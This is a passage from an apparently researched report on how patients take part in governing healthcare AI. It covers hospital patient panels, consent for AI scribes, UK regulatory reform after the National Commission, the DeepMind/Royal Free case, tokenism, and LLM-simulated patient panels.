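The Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital group, has the closest equivalent. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes its Health Data and Technology Advisory Board, which is made up of patients and local community members. Researchers, clinicians and managers can bring projects to the board for comment. The board has also developed a framework of what matters to patients and the community in an AI project, which gives its members some control over which questions are asked about a project, in addition to their comments on it.

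Two other Mayo bodies have more technical or strategic roles. One, made up of specialists, judges whether a tool is ready for clinical use, and the other advises leaders on policy and risks to the institution. Stroud and colleagues, who work at Mayo, present these arrangements as one hospital's approach and do not claim they are best practice.

TechTarget reports that at Mass General Brigham in Boston, working groups on patient experience and health equity inform a steering committee of senior leaders. The patient experience group could consist entirely of staff, so its existence is weak evidence that patients take part.

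UC Davis Health, also in California, asked many more people but in less depth. It emailed a survey about note-taking software to more than 9,000 patients and got about 1,900 replies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UC Davis uses patient feedback to guide AI scribe rollout*. Nearly half of those who replied thought the software would improve care, but respondents also raised concerns about accuracy, privacy and being recorded. Hospital leaders said the answers affected how they introduced the software and explained it to patients. They were already preparing to use it, so the survey was more likely to influence how they did so than whether they did.

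No NHS or other European hospital appears to have published an account of a panel like Stanford's. The two public contributors at Barts Health can block access to data, which is a stronger power, but their committee does not choose which tools the hospital buys. In Australia, researchers developing rules for AI in health services plan to hold review sessions with an existing consumer panel, according to *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI*.

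There also seems to be no survey of how many hospital AI committees include patients. The closest is a 2025 survey of 233 American health systems, in which 88% used AI but only 17% had mature governance and a complete AI strategy (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*). About 70% of finance chiefs said they had some kind of governance process (Fierce Healthcare, *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*). Many hospitals may therefore have no effective committee for patients to join.

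Mello and colleagues describe patients in the United States as "largely excluded" from committees where they exist. But *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, reports that more than one published framework recommends a committee that includes patients.

### Software that records consultations

Patients can help to answer several questions about ambient scribes, the note-taking software that UC Davis asked about. The software records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor should check before it enters the record. According to HealthTech (2026), when governance lacks a patient perspective, hospitals often introduce scribes inconsistently and patients may be unsure who can see their data.

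Stanford adopted an AI scribe before its patient panel started in autumn 2024. In March 2024, *AI technology takes notes for clinicians, allowing them more time with patients* (Armitage, 2024) reported that clinicians would soon have DAX Copilot, which the hospital had already piloted. HEAL-AI's report on Copilot is probably about the same product. If so, panel members could at most have influenced how the hospital continued to use it. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* reports that the hospital now consults patients on new tools before introducing them.

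Hospitals have to decide when to tell patients about AI and what to say. According to the Greenwall Foundation, Mello and Char propose basing this on how risky the tool is and whether patients could act on the information. By that standard, patients should hear about an AI scribe, because they can object to it or choose their words more carefully.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that hospitals should explain what AI does in a patient's care, not just that they use it. A notice reading "This clinic uses AI" would be accurate but too vague to meet that standard. "An app will record us and draft my notes, and I'll check them" comes much closer. A panel could quickly find out whether patients understand such an explanation and want to hear it before the day of the appointment.

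Consent is harder to get right. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide* (2026), written for Californian doctors, includes a sample entry for the patient's record stating that, before the visit began, the patient agreed aloud to be recorded. The entry shows that someone asked, but not whether the patient felt free to refuse. A patient who has waited months to see a specialist may not want to start the visit by objecting to the software.

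Researchers writing in JAMA Network Open recommend asking patients for consent to recording at several points and letting them agree for some visits but not others, according to TechTarget's *How to request patient consent for using ambient listening*. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), a study conducted with lawyers, suggests that hospitals repeatedly test the wording of the request with doctors. It would make sense to test it with patients too, since they have to answer it.

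Patients also need a practical way to refuse recording. HTN (2026) reports that patients are likely to hold back about mental and sexual health when software is recording. Many wanted a clear opt-out and asked about withdrawing consent later. A patient might be happy to be recorded discussing a painful knee but want the app off before mentioning depression, so a pause button could be more useful than a consent form covering the whole visit.

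Withdrawal after the visit is more complicated because the doctor still needs a note. The hospital could delete the audio and the transcript but keep the note, if its contract with the supplier allows this. Patients can say what they expect to happen to the audio, the transcript and the note, but lawyers and technical staff have to establish what is possible.

The hospital also has to plan for mistakes. Physicians Practice (2026) puts the error rate of modern scribes at about 1% to 3%, compared with 7% to 11% for dictation software. But scribes can make different kinds of mistakes, including inventing plausible details, leaving out important ones and attributing a statement to the wrong person. For example, a scribe could record a brother's heart attack as the patient's own.

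An average error rate counts a misspelt street name and a wrong dose as one error each. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* recommends that, before buying a tool, hospitals require error measures that correspond to concrete harms. Patients can help decide which harms to measure, and statisticians can then measure how often they occur. A panel could also reasonably decide how patients report a mistake in a note and how quickly someone should reply. But it has no special ability to judge whether the software is accurate enough to use.

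### Is a patient panel practical?

Technical details make it harder for patients to help choose AI tools. In *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives*, patients considered a tool that recommended a mental health referral if someone's risk of postpartum depression was above 30%. They had trouble understanding the risk scores and the reason for the threshold. One assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75% or 80%, and asked, "what about those people in the middle?"

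That patient had misunderstood the threshold but still asked a good question, because a hospital needs to decide what to offer people whose risk falls just below it. Stanford explains the tool in plain English, asks patients about their values and leaves the statistics to data scientists. Mello and colleagues' experience suggests that this can work with trained members, but it may be harder to repeat where fewer volunteers have had careers in computer science.

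Other critics worry about delay. In March 2024 the patient advocate Grace Cordovano heard a speaker on a panel of physicians say that clinical transformation with AI "is easier without patients", according to Health Populi's *Clinical transformation with AI is easier without patients* (2024). Cordovano replied that patients themselves use and create AI. Mello and colleagues report that, after a year, patients had given useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments". A video call with four people should fit fairly easily into a 30-day review, though 30 days is the lab's target, not a measured average.

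Not everyone wants health services to adopt AI quickly. Three-quarters of American adults worry that they will introduce it before properly assessing the risks, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI*.

The number of tools may be a bigger problem than the length of each review. A panel that discusses one tool a month can cover about 12 a year, but Sharp describes a market of "endless products". Somebody has to choose which tools the patients see, and a hospital could show them only the uncontroversial ones.

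Suppliers may also want to keep information about their products confidential. Stanford's panel works from a summary, and members don't need a supplier's code or prices to say whether they would want to be recorded. But a summary can only include what the supplier has told the hospital. If the supplier won't say how often its AI scribe invents a diagnosis, neither patients nor the hospital's experts can take that into account. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can demand test results and permission to share them with the panel. HEAL-AI's decision to publish some of its reports suggests that at least part of an assessment can be public.

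The objection that the hospital picks its own advisers is harder to answer. STAT describes the members as "handpicked". One of them, Eric Gries, cared for his wife while she had a mechanical heart pump and then a heart transplant, and later for a brother-in-law who also had a heart transplant. A random draw would be unlikely to select someone who knew the hospital so well, and Mello and colleagues value that knowledge most.

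Their experience is a reason to choose members for what they know, but it does not make the panel independent. Mello told STAT that clinicians and hospital leaders can easily "fall in love with technological solutions". Patients who volunteer at Stanford may be less attached to the technology, but, like the volunteers who advised on the Manchester cancer notes, they probably trust the people they advise more than most patients do. People who left Stanford after poor treatment, or could not afford to go there, are less likely to be on its list of volunteers.

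## Do patients take part in regulating and monitoring AI already in use?

Stanford's patient panel does most of its work before a tool is put into use. After that, hospital staff, the manufacturer and a regulator are supposed to check that the tool stays safe. Patients mostly take part by reporting problems or answering consultations. In the UK a national commission has reviewed these arrangements, and in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations.

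### Why a tool can get worse after approval

An AI model learns from past data, so its accuracy depends on new patients resembling those in that data. If a hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating an older population, the model may make more mistakes even though nobody has changed its code. Engineers call this performance drift. A manufacturer's software update can also lower accuracy for one group of patients while raising the average.

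Staff behaviour changes too. Doctors who check every result in the first month may check fewer once they trust the tool. Clinicians described this risk of over-reliance, particularly under time pressure, in the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA)'s *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*. The MHRA regulates medical devices in the UK, including AI with a medical purpose.

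These changes are hard to detect in a single hospital. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool used to miss 10% of cancers and now misses 15%. A hospital that scans 40 people with cancer a month would expect six misses instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. Over a year it would expect 72 instead of 48, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

But if one ethnic group makes up 5% of those patients, it has only 24 cancers a year. The expected number of misses rises from 2.4 to 3.6, and no audit could distinguish that increase from chance. If fifty such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 1,200 cancers in the group and 180 misses instead of 120, which would be strong evidence of a problem. A missed cancer can also take a year or more to come to light, so even a good audit partly measures the tool's past performance.

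### How a problem reaches the regulator

A hospital can audit a tool by comparing its results with what doctors later found. Staff who notice a mistake can record it as a safety incident and tell the manufacturer, which should check whether the same fault affects other hospitals. Serious cases should reach the MHRA from the manufacturer or through the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from staff and the public about suspected problems with medicines and devices. The regulator can then warn hospitals or take action against the product.

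Much of this chain depends on someone suspecting the software. In MHRA focus groups, 117 people from 31 professional and provider organisations described a limited ability to capture incidents and near misses, trouble tracking performance over time, and a lack of resources for continuous checks. At a meeting with the trade body techUK, eight organisations, mostly healthcare AI companies, thought the Yellow Card scheme suited AI poorly because it is built around a fixed product, and that reports from clinicians would not be enough. They suggested building logs into the tools and connecting incident reporting to patients' electronic records.

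Automatic logs would suit the companies, but the argument for them is sound. A log can cover every use of a tool, whereas an incident report depends on someone noticing a mistake and having time to write it down.

How much a patient can notice depends on the tool. Someone who reads a letter drafted by an AI scribe may spot a drug they have never taken. A patient whose appointment is months away may suspect that something went wrong, but not that booking software gave them low priority. Software that reads scans may leave the patient nothing to notice. A woman could learn a year later that her cancer was missed and never find out that AI had examined her mammogram.

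Digital Health's *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* describes a survey by the Patients Association, a charity, in which 71% of 243 respondents said it was very important to tell patients when AI is used in their care. Almost half believed AI had been used in their own care. People who answer a charity's survey may be more interested in the subject than most patients, yet many of them did not know for certain whether it had been.

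Better information would help, but some patients would probably still report less than others. In the American survey of people who had read their medical notes, those with less education reported fewer serious mistakes. A regulator that waited for complaints could therefore miss a fault affecting the patients least likely to complain.

### Who spoke for patients on the National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. The commission was independent but had no statutory powers. The membership list in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* named 12 members in April 2026, including professors, doctors, a lawyer and the heads of several health organisations. It described none of them as a patient or lay member.

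The deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, came closest to representing patients. Hughes, a GP, is the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, whose job is to promote patients' safety and investigate threats to it. This gave patients' interests a senior advocate, but hearing from many patients as an official is different from taking part as a patient. The commission also had four working groups, according to HSSIB, and patients may have sat on them.

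MHRA's *Shaping the future of healthcare* (2026) says the commission's work must have patients and the public "at the centre of how AI is introduced into healthcare". In practice, most of the patients and members of the public who contributed did so by being consulted.

| Exercise | Who took part | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Call for evidence | 761 responses from the public, health staff, providers and industry | Online survey, open for about six weeks |
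| National Voices groups | 11 young people, 9 unpaid carers and 6 people with a learning disability | Three two-hour online workshops |
| Health Foundation deliberation | 75 or 78 members of the public (official documents differ) | A series of workshops in three places |
| Open public meeting | 363 people watching live | One-hour webinar with 180 questions, some sent in advance |
| Professional focus groups | 117 people from 31 organisations | Two-hour online discussions |
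| techUK meeting | Eight organisations | One discussion in person |

The government says the commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. The exercises in the table account for about 1,350 of them. Most of the others probably answered polls and surveys, which do not let people question a regulator or revise a draft.

In the call for evidence, 77% of the patients and members of the public who responded thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents found them restrictive. The figures show that a commission that heard mainly from companies would have received very different advice, but they don't measure national opinion, because respondents chose to take part.

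The National Voices groups are particularly useful because they include people whom official consultations often miss. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, asked the groups to discuss an AI scribe, a triage and booking system, and a diagnostic tool. Participants wanted thorough testing before use, active monitoring afterwards, and a clear way to halt a system that was causing harm. They also expected several groups, including the voluntary sector, to share governance. People with a learning disability set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions.

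The Health Foundation's deliberation was the best placed to reach the commissioners. Its report came out on the same day as their recommendations, but the MHRA says they had already received an advance copy and a briefing. Representatives of the commission also helped to design the research and could watch the discussions, and the charity's chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, was a commissioner. The commissioners therefore probably read the findings, but these ties make it harder to regard the findings as an outside check on the commission.

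### What the commission recommended

According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wanted AI medical devices to be monitored continuously throughout their working lives, instead of a single approval. It also recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, a proportionate way to keep patients informed about AI in their care, and an easy way for the public to search for safety information about a specific device, including adverse incidents.

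HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recommendations that manufacturers report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting when it gets worse. The commission also called for patient and public engagement, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. It asked the health department to bring organisations together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

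Most of this matches what the public had asked for, and according to the press release, the recommendations "respond directly" to those views. But continuous monitoring was also popular with professionals and much of the industry, so nobody can say how much difference the patients made. Haris Shuaib, who runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, praised the recommendation, as did the president of the Royal College of Radiologists.

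The public search is easier to connect to patients. In its response to the call for evidence, the Patients Association proposed a public list of approved AI tools, explaining what each one does, what it has been tested for and its limitations. The commission's version is similar and usefully adds adverse incidents. Others may well have suggested the same idea, so it is only plausible that patients influenced the commission.

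A list of incidents could also mislead people unless it shows how often hospitals use each tool. For example, if one tool had ten incident reports after a million scans and another had three after 10,000, the second would look safer on a simple list, even though its reporting rate would be 30 times higher. Even the rate would partly reflect how carefully each hospital looks for mistakes.

Another gap concerns AI scribes, the tools whose mistakes patients are most likely to see. HTN reports that, under MHRA guidance, some products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Monitoring rules written for medical devices would not cover them unless the definition changed. The commission recommended clarifying the definition. It was also concerned that many manufacturers place their own AI products in Class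 I, the lowest-risk category, which leaves regulators with limited understanding of the risks to patients.

The commission's most difficult recommendation from a patient's point of view is staged authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a promising new model under close supervision while its manufacturer collected evidence for a fuller authorisation. This could bring benefits sooner and reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, but the first patients would be treated with a tool whose safety in ordinary use was still uncertain. The National Voices participants had put safety ahead of innovation, and the young people among them wanted governance in place before widespread adoption. Whether staged authorisation satisfies them will depend on details such as what the first patients are told and what result would end the trial.

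### What the government has promised

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) appeared on 6 October, less than four weeks after the recommendations. It accepts all 44 recommendations and sets out initial next steps for each. The Irish jury on medical AI never got a point-by-point answer like this. A full reply was much more likely for the British commission because it was set up by the regulator it advised and consisted largely of senior experts.

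Accepting a recommendation is a long way from carrying it out. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists the main dates:

- By December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on how manufacturers should manage changes to AI devices.
- In 2027, it is to begin consulting on which products count as medical devices and how to classify them.
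- By spring 2027, the government is to publish a roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The government has promised only to explore staged authorisation. The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it tests ways of regulating AI devices before changing the rules for everyone. According to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), this phase will focus on monitoring devices after they reach the market. Neither announcement describes a role for patients.

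Funding is a larger uncertainty, because the commitments with set dates come with no announced budget for hospitals or for involving patients. The commission worked within existing government funding, and its members were unpaid. Continuous monitoring will cost much more, because hospitals need people to collect the results, compare them with patients' outcomes and follow up anything unusual. Dixon said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to do this.

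MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) tells patients that the changes could make it easier to report a worry and could give them more influence over how health services use AI. These are different kinds of power, because a patient who reports a worry supplies information, but somebody else decides whether it matters.

A standing lay panel could have a say in whether to suspend a tool if its members saw live performance data and could request a suspension. Neither the government's press release on the recommendations nor HTN's summary mentions such a panel, but the roadmap could still create one, and an individual hospital could have one without publicising it. So far, the participants who wanted a way to halt harmful systems have been offered a regulator with stronger powers, but they have no stated role in deciding when it should use them.

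### The patient committee in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has given patients a more regular role through its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, made up of patients, carers and people who represent them. The committee advises the FDA on these devices but does not decide whether to approve or withdraw one.

On 22 October 2020 the committee met to discuss AI in medical devices, including what makes patients trust it. In January 2021 the FDA referred to the meeting in an action plan for AI software and promised a public workshop on what manufacturers should tell users. It held the workshop that October. The meeting therefore had a documented effect on the agency's plans, though the immediate result was more discussion rather than a new rule.

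In November 2024 the FDA consulted a separate group, the Digital Health Advisory Committee, about generative AI devices. Its members are mainly technical and clinical specialists. Because the agency can choose which committee to consult, having a patient committee does not guarantee that patients will lead the discussion of each new kind of AI.

The American committee can return to a subject as the technology changes. The British commission was temporary, and the MHRA's *Summary minutes* for December 2025 show monthly meetings planned only until May 2026. However, the commission received an answer to every recommendation. Neither body was responsible for monitoring how a particular tool performs from month to month.

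### Healthwatch and its planned abolition

England already has a network that collects patients' experiences of care, made up of Healthwatch England nationally and a local Healthwatch in each council area. Local staff and volunteers can visit many health and care services to see how they work, and can publish recommendations that the services have to respond to. If several patients told their local Healthwatch that a hospital's AI scribe had put wrong information in their letters, it could connect complaints that each patient had thought were a one-off.

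Healthwatch would be much less useful for finding faults that patients cannot see. A visitor to a breast screening clinic can ask whether women know about the AI, but would need the hospital's data to discover that the AI was missing more cancers than before.

In July 2025 the government announced plans to abolish both the national and the local bodies, a change that requires legislation. The health department would take over the national work. The NHS boards that plan and pay for local services would take over the local work on health, and councils would take over the local work on social care. Supporters can argue that these organisations are better placed to act on what patients tell them, but a board that had paid for an AI tool would also be responsible for collecting complaints about it.

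## When does involvement become tokenistic?

Abolishing Healthwatch requires a law, so people will have a chance to object. Most patient groups lose their influence less visibly, while they continue to meet. A panel is tokenistic when it has no realistic chance of persuading the decision-maker. Losing an argument doesn't make it tokenistic, because a decision-maker can listen properly and still disagree.

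### How panels lose influence

An outsider can rarely tell whether a decision-maker was listening, but can often check dates, papers and replies.

| How the panel loses influence | What an outsider could look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers ask too late | A contract, grant or approval dated before the panel's first discussion | NHS England's data advisers heard about three approvals that an executive had already given |
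| Staff select the papers | Minutes that list fewer documents than the decision-maker had | The same advisers received "curated" papers and a single question |
| Members can discuss only wording | Recorded changes that all concern leaflets, posters or consent forms | Advisers to a trial about AI and surgery improved the patient materials but had no say over its outcomes |
| Nobody replies | Recommendations with no written answer, or one vague answer to all of them | The Irish jury on medical AI got no published response to each of its 25 recommendations |
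| The organisation closes the panel | Unfinished work that no other body takes over | DeepMind Health's reviewers lost their role when the company moved the work to Google |

None of these signs is conclusive. A well-designed study, for example, may only need a better leaflet. A panel that sees a short summary after the hospital has signed the contract is more worrying. With Foresight, outsiders can't check most of these signs because nobody has published what the public contributors read or said.

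Involvement often becomes tokenistic without anyone intending to sideline patients. *Patient and public involvement in research* (Jackson, Pinnock and colleagues, 2020) points out that money for involvement usually arrives only after researchers have won a grant, by which time they have designed the study. Patients who help with the application may have to cover their own expenses, and if it fails, there is no money to pay them for their time.

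Some researchers recruit patients because a funder requires it, without deciding what the patients are for. *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry* (Friesen, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) quotes one who admitted to "a degree of tokenism" and said that "none of us knew quite why" the patient was there. It also cites interviews at London mental health trusts, where managers saw involvement partly as a way to justify their decisions and nurses called it "misplaced political correctness".

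Organisers can also choose members who already agree with them. Friesen and colleagues describe an autism research consortium that followed the involvement guidelines exactly but organised the work to include only people who viewed autism as an illness to treat and drugs as a suitable treatment. None of the signs in the table would reveal this, since an agreeable panel could meet early, read every paper and receive a full reply. To detect it, an outsider would have to compare the members' views with those of known critics who were not on the panel.

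### Who is missing?

McKay and colleagues reported that patient panels skew towards older, white and well-educated members, and this skew also appears in healthcare generally. According to Ocloo and Matthews, organisations often handpick one or two representatives, who are less likely to come from minority ethnic groups and are often middle class. Their review was selective and ended in 2016, so it is weak evidence about who sits on today's AI panels, but the barriers it describes still exist.

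They list prisoners, homeless people, Travellers, deaf people and people who speak little English among those whom organisers tend to leave out. Organisers may also consider some people, such as those with dementia, too expensive or difficult to include. Many of these groups have greater health needs than average. Some probably also have less complete medical records, which can make a model less accurate for them. A panel without them therefore lacks the members most likely to ask about gaps in the records.

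Ocloo and Matthews list late payment and non-payment among the barriers to involvement for people with little money. A cleaner might lose two hours' wages by attending a two-hour meeting on a weekday afternoon, while a retired teacher might lose nothing. The form of payment matters too. In 2018 DeepMind Health was paying its patient group in Marks & Spencer vouchers, and its reviewers said this put the poorest at the greatest disadvantage.

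Jackson and colleagues describe the patient group at the Asthma UK Centre for Applied Research, which has more than 100 volunteers. The centre advertises opportunities by email and social media and allocates them first come, first served. Members like the flexibility, and someone with severe asthma may find email much easier than travelling. But the system favours people who check their messages often, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on email and phone excludes some of the public.

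**Repeat recruitment.** The asthma centre found its first members through clinics and existing involvement groups, and researchers already knew three of its four patient leads from earlier projects. Recruiting familiar people saves time, and they know what to expect. But if each project recruits from the last one, any group missing at the start is likely to stay missing. AI-Multiply's London workshops avoided this by recruiting through a local charity.

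### Does long service help or harm?

Critics worry that patients who serve for years become "professionalised" and may no longer resemble the people they are supposed to speak for. Some also depend on involvement for their income, which gives them a reason not to annoy the researchers who invite them back.

Friesen and colleagues take these worries seriously but think it is riskier to keep patients inexperienced. If patients never learn about statistics or trial design, researchers will keep control of every decision that requires that knowledge. This argument applies strongly to AI, where a newcomer may need months to learn enough to question a choice of training data. At the asthma centre, experienced patient leads sit on the management committee and are co-applicants for grants, and a member's suggestion led to a doctoral project. This is the centre's own account, but it describes more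 influence than most newcomers could expect.

Experience can also create a hierarchy among patients, with a few trained members speaking for everyone else. Long-serving members, like lay advisers who work in the field, may come to accept practices that would surprise a newcomer.

Length of service may matter less than what a member stands to lose by speaking up. Someone in the last year of a fixed term, with another source of income, risks less by being blunt than a newcomer hoping to be invited back.

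### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In late 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust in London, gave Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury, which is sudden and often has no early symptoms.

At the time, Streams displayed alerts from a standard NHS algorithm on a phone or tablet. It did not use AI, although DeepMind expected to add it later, so NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Who Watches the Machines?* is wrong to present the case as a rare failure of AI in the NHS. John Uttley, the NHS innovation director who wrote the article, more convincingly blames poor oversight and a lack of patient involvement.

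In July 2017, the data protection regulator found that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act and that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information (ICO, *Royal Free*, 2017). The trust had also failed to show that the test needed so many records (Inside Privacy, *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*). Patients had no real opportunity to object because the trust had told them too little.

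The ICO could impose fines of up to £500,000, but it asked the trust to sign an undertaking instead. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. The audit, published in 2018, found that the trust's use of Streams was lawful but that some areas needed improvement.

DeepMind (2017) admitted that in its rush to work with nurses and doctors it had not done enough to inform patients or "invite them to challenge and shape our priorities". The users it involved were clinicians, who could judge whether an alert was useful. Patients had a stronger claim than clinicians to say whether a company should hold their records.

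Patients later failed to get redress in court. Andrew Prismall, a Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. Tobin (2024) reports in *Google Defeats UK Privacy Lawsuit Over Medical Data Deal* that the High Court threw out the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal in December 2024. The High Court found that Prismall had no prospect of showing that DeepMind had misused every person's private information. A claim on behalf of so many people is hard to win when their records and circumstances differ, and collective oversight could fill that gap.

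### DeepMind's independent reviewers

DeepMind announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched its health division in February 2016, two months before New Scientist's critical report on the Royal Free data sharing. Research Professional News describes the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project, but DeepMind says it invited the reviewers long before any criticism. Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June, after the New Scientist report. On either account, DeepMind already had the records when it invited the reviewers.

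The nine members were experts and public figures, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, so this was not a patient panel. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote that the company identified the fields it needed, such as clinical outcomes, and looked for leading people in each. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) calls the members "experts in their fields". However, a critic pointed out in Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* that none of them specialised in data protection.

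Members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusually strong powers to investigate, but no stated power to stop a project. According to the panel (2017), they signed no non-disclosure agreements, set their own agenda, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and had £50,000 a year to hire outside experts without the company's approval. They also had to publish an annual report.

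The reviewers commissioned a legal opinion and a security review for the first report. The lawyers concluded that DeepMind had acted only on the Royal Free's behalf, so the trust was responsible for any breach of data protection law. The security firm found 11 weaknesses, ten of them minor and one moderate. The reviewers also criticised DeepMind for doing too little to engage the public, particularly about its links with Google.

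DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers Annual Report 2017 DMH Response* (2017) summarises the reviewers' recommendations and sets out the changes the company was making. By the following year, the company had dealt with the security weaknesses and added a warning to Streams for when a phone loses its signal. Few of the patient panels described so far can point to as many traceable changes, but these came from professional reviewers and the specialists they hired.

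DeepMind ran a separate online group of more than 50 patients and carers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) called patients' work on a breast screening project "exemplary" because it had a clear purpose. Elsewhere, members felt valued but were "not always sure what they are there to do". The panel criticised the use of vouchers and the group's lack of ethnic and social diversity. It suggested giving patients a voice in the company's leadership, perhaps eventually through a formal advisory board.

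The same report proposed paying the previously unpaid reviewers £6,157 a year. It also gave DeepMind more control over the panel. The company's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and reviewers would give five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The notice period seems reasonable, but the power over appointments made it easier for the company to keep out a difficult critic. One of the three new reviewers was Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, so patients' organisations were represented on the panel.

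On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018), the announcement, promised that NHS partners would keep control of patient data but did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

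There is no evidence that Google closed the panel because of its criticisms, and a company may reasonably reorganise its oversight when it moves a team. But the closure came at a bad time for patients, just as DeepMind's relationship with Google became much closer. The reviewers had warned two years running that DeepMind was not explaining that relationship. They had also written 12 principles, on subjects such as privacy and reasonable profit, and planned to judge the company against them every year. Because the panel depended on the company it was reviewing, its freedom to speak and its budget could not protect it from closure.

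### Can software stand in for patients?

In July 2025 NHS Golden Jubilee, a Scottish hospital, announced an experiment with simulated patient panels. Andrew Steele, a volunteer there, built them by combining large language models with UK census data, according to HTN's *AI-simulated PPIE panels using large language models*. When a researcher submits a study proposal or leaflet, the software generates comments from imaginary patients with a range of backgrounds and illnesses. This takes minutes, whereas feedback from real people typically takes weeks.

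The hospital said involvement coordinators had rated the software's feedback about as relevant and valuable as that of human panels. This is encouraging if the software is meant to find jargon in a leaflet, but it may also mean that the human panels had little opportunity to say anything more important. Colin Berry, the hospital's research director, said the aim was to widen access to human input rather than replace it.

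In 2026, Steele and colleagues published Panelyze, software that uses Anthropic's Claude to play the patients and the person chairing their discussion. Three involvement professionals and a member of the public criticised it that September in a viewpoint article, *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* (Lammons, Wallis and colleagues, 2026). They accept that Steele's team saw Panelyze as a first step before human involvement, but they object to the claim that it provides "lived experience" insights, and warn of "an elaborate and compelling route back to tokenism". They acknowledge that such software could displace involvement professionals, so they have a stake in the argument, but their main objections do not depend on that stake.

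The software can match the imaginary patients to the census by age and ethnicity, but this does not make their opinions representative, because a language model writes what they say based on patterns in its training text. If that text contains little from Bangladeshi women with kidney disease, labelling an imaginary patient as one does not supply their missing views.

Generating more personas does not help either. Asking 80 randomly chosen people instead of 20 would halve the margin of error, from about 22 percentage points to 11, but adding personas only gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to write.

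Even summarising what real patients have said is difficult for these systems. Picker's *Lost in translation* (2026) compared accounts from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude with the results of the 2024 survey of adult inpatients in England. It found that the systems generally got the headline figures right but could give different accounts of similar evidence, and that they were more likely to alter information about inequalities and patients' own descriptions. A panel should be able to add most in those two areas.

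A researcher could still use simulation to find confusing sentences or practise answering hostile questions, leaving more time in meetings with patients for decisions that matter. Generative AI can also help real people take part. Lammons and colleagues recommend it for translation, captions and helping some neurodivergent contributors prepare, as long as the people concerned agree.

A simulated patient cannot consent to anything. When the Manchester cancer survivors accepted a greater privacy risk so that researchers could use recent notes, they at least had medical records of their own. A simulated patient has no records to expose, so its agreement is no evidence that anyone accepts the risk.

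Simulated patients also cannot hold anyone to account. DeepMind's reviewers could commission a legal opinion or call a journalist, whereas a researcher who dislikes a simulated patient's answer can change the prompt and run it again.

A model also cannot report patient experiences that arose after it was trained. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe starts leaving out what patients say through an interpreter. The patients may be the first to know. A model might predict that such a fault is possible, which would be a useful prompt for testing, but someone still has to ask the patients whether it is happening.

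Organisations will be most tempted to substitute simulation for real involvement where money is short. Lammons and colleagues describe redundancies in the NHS and universities, and the sudden end in January 2026 of a national centre that NIHR had set up to coordinate public involvement. A manager who has lost the staff to run a panel may find it hard to turn down a simulated one that costs almost nothing.

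### Does involvement have to prove its worth?

Many funders and universities want to measure what involvement achieves. It takes public money and patients' time, so it is fair to ask whether it improves research. Friesen and colleagues cite evidence that it can. In one study, patients who helped to analyse interviews about mental health care identified themes that the other researchers had missed. Involvement has also improved recruitment to studies.

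Others argue that people have a right to a say in research that affects them, even if their involvement doesn't improve the results, much as citizens have a right to vote even if voting doesn't improve the government. In psychiatry, the case rests partly on a history of abuse and forced treatment, and on the slogan "nothing about us without us".

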